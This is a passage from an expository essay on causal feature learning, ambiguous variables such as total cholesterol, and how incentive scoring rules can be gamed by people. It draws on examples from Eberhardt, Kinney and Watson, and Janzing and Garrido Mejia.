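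1. Use the records to sort the states into observational groups.
2. Run an experiment on one state from each group.
3. Merge the groups whose experiments give the same result.

Eberhardt illustrates this with images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Only the horizontal bar affects whether a behaviour occurs, but a hidden common cause makes the vertical bar predict it too. The records yield four groups of images, in which the behaviour variable is 0 with probability 0, .33, .66 and 1. Experiments yield only two probabilities, .17 and .83, so the four groups merge into two. Four experiments are enough, however many images there are. Chalupka, Eberhardt and colleagues also applied causal feature learning to wind speeds and sea temperatures in the Pacific, where it identified the El Niño weather pattern without being set up to detect it.

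The theorem holds because a hidden cause can easily create a difference in the records where no causal difference exists, but it can mask a real difference only by cancelling it exactly. Suppose one kind of patch raises skill by 2 points and another by 1. The difference would be missing from the records only if the people who write the second kind were already exactly 1 point more skilled. If they were 1.01 points more skilled, a difference would appear in a large enough set of records.

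This resembles the usual defence of faithfulness and has a similar weakness, because some mechanisms produce exact cancellation. Suppose a school gives extra tuition to pupils on its weaker course until their results match those of pupils on the stronger one. Grouping the courses by recorded results would then put them together, although switching a pupil between them without changing her tuition would change her results. With limited data, a near cancellation can be as misleading as an exact one. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, also note that the theorem matters only if one accepts its way of measuring how common the exceptions are.

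In the cholesterol example, the theorem does not reduce the number of experiments, because the four states have four different observed risks and each needs its own experiment. It would reduce the number for a company that could use its records to sort a hundred kinds of contribution into five groups. But a kind of contribution that appears only after the company announces a reward is not in the records, so the company has to test it separately.

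### Four options for an ambiguous feature

An insurer that finds total cholesterol ambiguous can score its components separately, treat them as a single vector, drop the feature, or restrict how customers may change it.

**Scoring the components separately** is attractive when they are easy to measure. An ordinary blood test, for example, can report both HDL and LDL cholesterol. Separate scores also improve prediction. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, total cholesterol accounts for about 5% of the variance in heart disease, while HDL and LDL together account for about 22%. Open-source contributions are harder to score this way because someone has to read each one to decide whether it is a patch or a trivial edit.

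Each component also becomes a new target. If the company rewards each patch, an applicant can divide one patch into four small ones, which raises her count by three without improving her skill. The number of patches is then ambiguous too, and the genetic evidence suggested that HDL may be as well. Splitting a variable also requires people to agree on its parts, and Dong argues that they don't for some social categories, such as race. If some researchers think a feature consists of A, B and C, and others think it consists of only A and B, they will disagree about what it means to change the feature, and better measurement won't settle the disagreement.

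**Keeping a vector** means treating the list of components as one variable, without adding them up or judging each one alone. This matters when components work only in combination. In Xia and Bareinboim's example of a two-dose drug, a single dose does nothing. A rule that gave points for each dose would reward patients who took only one, while a rule based on the pair could reward only those who took both. But a designer needs evidence about the effect of each combination people might choose, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from four with two yes-or-no components to 1,024 with ten.

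Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, compare similar options for discovering what causes what, such as whether sea temperatures across the Pacific affect air pressure across the Atlantic. If researchers treat every point on the map as a separate variable, they need a great many statistical tests, and their results depend on how fine the map is. They can instead reduce each ocean to a single number, but they may then miss the effect altogether, for instance by keeping only the strongest pattern of variation in each ocean when the causal link runs between two weaker ones.

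Ninad and colleagues consider it sounder to keep each region as a vector, but statistical tests on long vectors are unreliable. As a compromise, they offer a procedure called Adag, which adjusts how much the researcher aggregates until the coarse data are sufficiently consistent with the detailed data. They warn that this checks only whether the aggregate is suitable for discovering the causal graph. To estimate the size of an effect, a researcher should go back to the vectors unless there is separate evidence that the aggregate is valid. An insurer couldn't use this check alone to decide whether lowering total cholesterol is an improvement.

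**Dropping the feature** removes any reason to game it. In the cholesterol example, the insurer would lose little predictive accuracy, since total cholesterol accounts for only 5% of the variance. But it would lose any improvement the discount might have brought.

**Restricting how people may change the feature** keeps the total but adds conditions to the reward. An insurer that gives a discount for a BMI below 30 could exclude smokers, and one that rewards lower total cholesterol could require evidence that LDL fell. Checking these conditions usually requires another measurement, so this option can cost as much as splitting the feature. The conditions may also exclude customers who improved in a way the insurer didn't think of. If the insurer cares only about the average, enforcement can be imperfect as long as the share who qualify by lowering HDL stays below the 2/7 found earlier.

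Another restriction limits which people are included rather than which methods they can use. In Dong's example, more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable. But two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently, so increasing diversity may not make a habitat more stable. Comparing only habitats with similar interactions reduces the problem. Similarly, an insurer could offer its discount only to customers who can't change their low HDL.

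### Whether refinement ends in a privileged description

Even if splitting a feature produces parts that are also ambiguous, further splitting might eventually reach variables that everybody should use. Eberhardt says in the slides that causal feature learning identifies "a privileged level of aggregation", which keeps exactly the causal information in the detailed system. Splitting can stop at that level because further distinctions make no difference to the outcome.

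This answers the question of how finely to divide the states, but not which variables to describe them with. Eberhardt (2016) takes up the second question in *Green and grue causal variables*. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if people first examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. "Bleen" reverses the colours. The words seem artificial because their definitions mention a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" and "blue". Eberhardt extends Spirtes's result about the two particles to linear causal models in general, and asks whether interventions or a preference for simplicity can select the right variables.

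The cholesterol example of Jørgensen and colleagues shows why interventions may not be enough. On average, the heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Let T be the total, LDL + HDL, and D the difference, LDL − HDL. The same relation is then

score = 0.5T + 1.5D.

Total cholesterol now has one definite effect, since raising T by one while D stays fixed always raises the score by half a point. But as with the two particles, changing one variable in either description means changing both in the other. We can learn from an experiment what each action does to the score, but not which action changes only one variable.

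Both equations have two terms, so simplicity doesn't help in choosing between them, though one pair of variables may give a simpler description of the drugs and diets that people can use.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia go further and define causal direction by the available actions. In their earlier example of averages, whether X caused Y or Y caused X depended on which components people could change. Another of their examples shows that causal direction can depend on the available actions even when neither variable is an average.

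An urn contains five blue balls and five red ones. A player can replace a red ball with a blue one or the reverse, or add or remove a red ball. Replacing a red ball leaves six blue and four red, so the number of red balls is still 10 minus the number of blue ones. Adding a red ball changes this relation but not the number of blue balls. Janzing and Garrido Mejia say that X causes Y if some basic actions change X while preserving the relation between X and Y, and the rest change that relation but not X. By this definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls.

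If the player can add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction reverses, even though replacing one colour with the other is the same action as before. The replacement counts as an intervention on blue in the first game and on red in the second because the player's other available actions differ. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this dependence on other actions may be worrying, but see no way to avoid it when a system's physical workings don't show which variable an action changes.

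They think some lists of actions are better than others. In another example, a ball rolls down a track and a sensor measures its speed. One can easily change where the ball starts, or move the sensor. To change how fast the balls go while preserving the relation that lets one infer the starting point from the speed, one would have to adjust both the starting point and the sensor in a carefully matched way. The natural causal direction, from starting point to speed, is the one that fits the simple actions. For a scoring rule, which actions are simple depends on what people can do and how much effort or money it takes, and this can change.

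### Choosing variables by what people care about

Kinney and Watson argue that causal feature learning ignores the purposes of the people who use the variables. They give a person's chances of dying at various ages under three smoking habits, and assign a utility to each combination of habit and age at death, measuring how much the person values it. The last column gives the expected utility of each habit, calculated from their figures.

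| Habit | Dies before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | .026 | .25 | .698 | .026 | 1,772 |
| Smokes another brand | .024 | .25 | .702 | .024 | 1,729 |
| Doesn't smoke | .001 | .05 | .948 | .001 | 1,947 |

The causal partition keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because .026 differs from .024. For most purposes this difference is trivial, and we would rather distinguish only smokers from non-smokers. Causal feature learning also merges outcomes that are equally likely under every intervention. In each row, dying before 50 is exactly as likely as living to 90 or beyond, so the method merges these two outcomes.

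Kinney and Watson propose a pragmatic version. It merges two values of the cause if both give the highest expected utility available or if neither does. For example, not smoking has the highest expected utility, so the two kinds of smoking merge. It merges two outcomes only if the person values them equally whatever she does, so dying young and dying old stay separate.

The objection about outcomes matters less for gaming, because the designer specifies the outcome in advance and nobody has to merge its values. The pragmatic rule for causes is also too coarse for judging changes. In the first version of the cholesterol example, someone who cares only about heart disease would do best with high HDL and low LDL, where the risk is .1. The rule merges the other three states, whose risks are .3, .4 and .8. A customer who lowers her LDL and cuts her risk from .8 to .4 would therefore stay in the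 same category despite this large improvement. This isn't a problem for someone choosing what to do, because they only need to identify the best option.

A rule that merged states with equal expected utility would suit verdicts better, and it can change which features are ambiguous. Suppose an insurer considers heart disease and Disease 1 equally bad and wants to minimise the expected number of these illnesses per customer. Adding the two probabilities for each state gives the following:

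- With low HDL and low LDL, the expected number is .4 + .2 = .6.
- With high HDL and low LDL, it is .1 + .9 = 1.
- With low HDL and high LDL, it is .8 + .2 = 1.
- With high HDL and high LDL, it is .3 + .9 = 1.2.

The two states with a Medium total now have the same value. For this insurer, total cholesterol has a single effect, and lowering it is an improvement however a customer does it. A customer who moves from High to Medium by lowering HDL raises her risk of heart disease from .3 to .8 but lowers her risk of Disease 1 from .9 to .2. Total cholesterol was ambiguous for heart disease but is unambiguous for the two illnesses combined, although neither the biology nor the available actions have changed.

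### Fine models against actions and purposes

One could conclude either that a sufficiently detailed model settles every verdict, or that verdicts always depend on the available actions and on someone's purposes.

The best argument for the detailed model is that redescribing the variables never changes what an action does. If a customer lowers her LDL by one unit, the equation in LDL and HDL predicts that her heart disease score will fall by 2. In the other description, the total and the difference each fall by one, so the score falls by 0.5 + 1.5, again 2. The causal partition is safe from Goodman's puzzle for the same reason. It groups whole states, which are the same whether we describe them by LDL and HDL or by the total and the difference. How much of the effect we attribute to each variable does depend on the description. So once someone has acted and we know the effect, there is a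 fact about whether the outcome improved.

A defender of relativity can reply that this assumes a particular outcome and level of detail. Two insurers can use the same detailed model and reach opposite verdicts on the customer who lowers HDL, if one counts two illnesses and the other counts only one. No model describes everything about an action, so "sufficiently detailed" also has to mean detailed enough for the chosen outcome. A designer who adds detail only when a result conflicts with her model risks the circular reasoning about interventions described earlier.

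Woodward agrees that the choice of variables depends on the goals of an inquiry, but he denies that this makes causal claims a matter of taste. Once someone has specified a goal, the system under study determines which variables serve it. On this view, the two insurers are asking different questions, each with one correct answer, so they don't disagree about any fact.

The dependence on available actions is harder to remove, though in physics we can often ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the moon's gravity and the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newton's theory to calculate what would happen to the tides if the pull alone were different. Many philosophers think that is enough to call the moon's gravity a cause.

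A company that plans to reward patches has to judge its scoring rule before anyone has responded to it. Even with a complete model of how every kind of patch affects skill, the company couldn't tell whether the rule would bring improvement or gaming unless it also knew which kinds applicants would find easiest to write.
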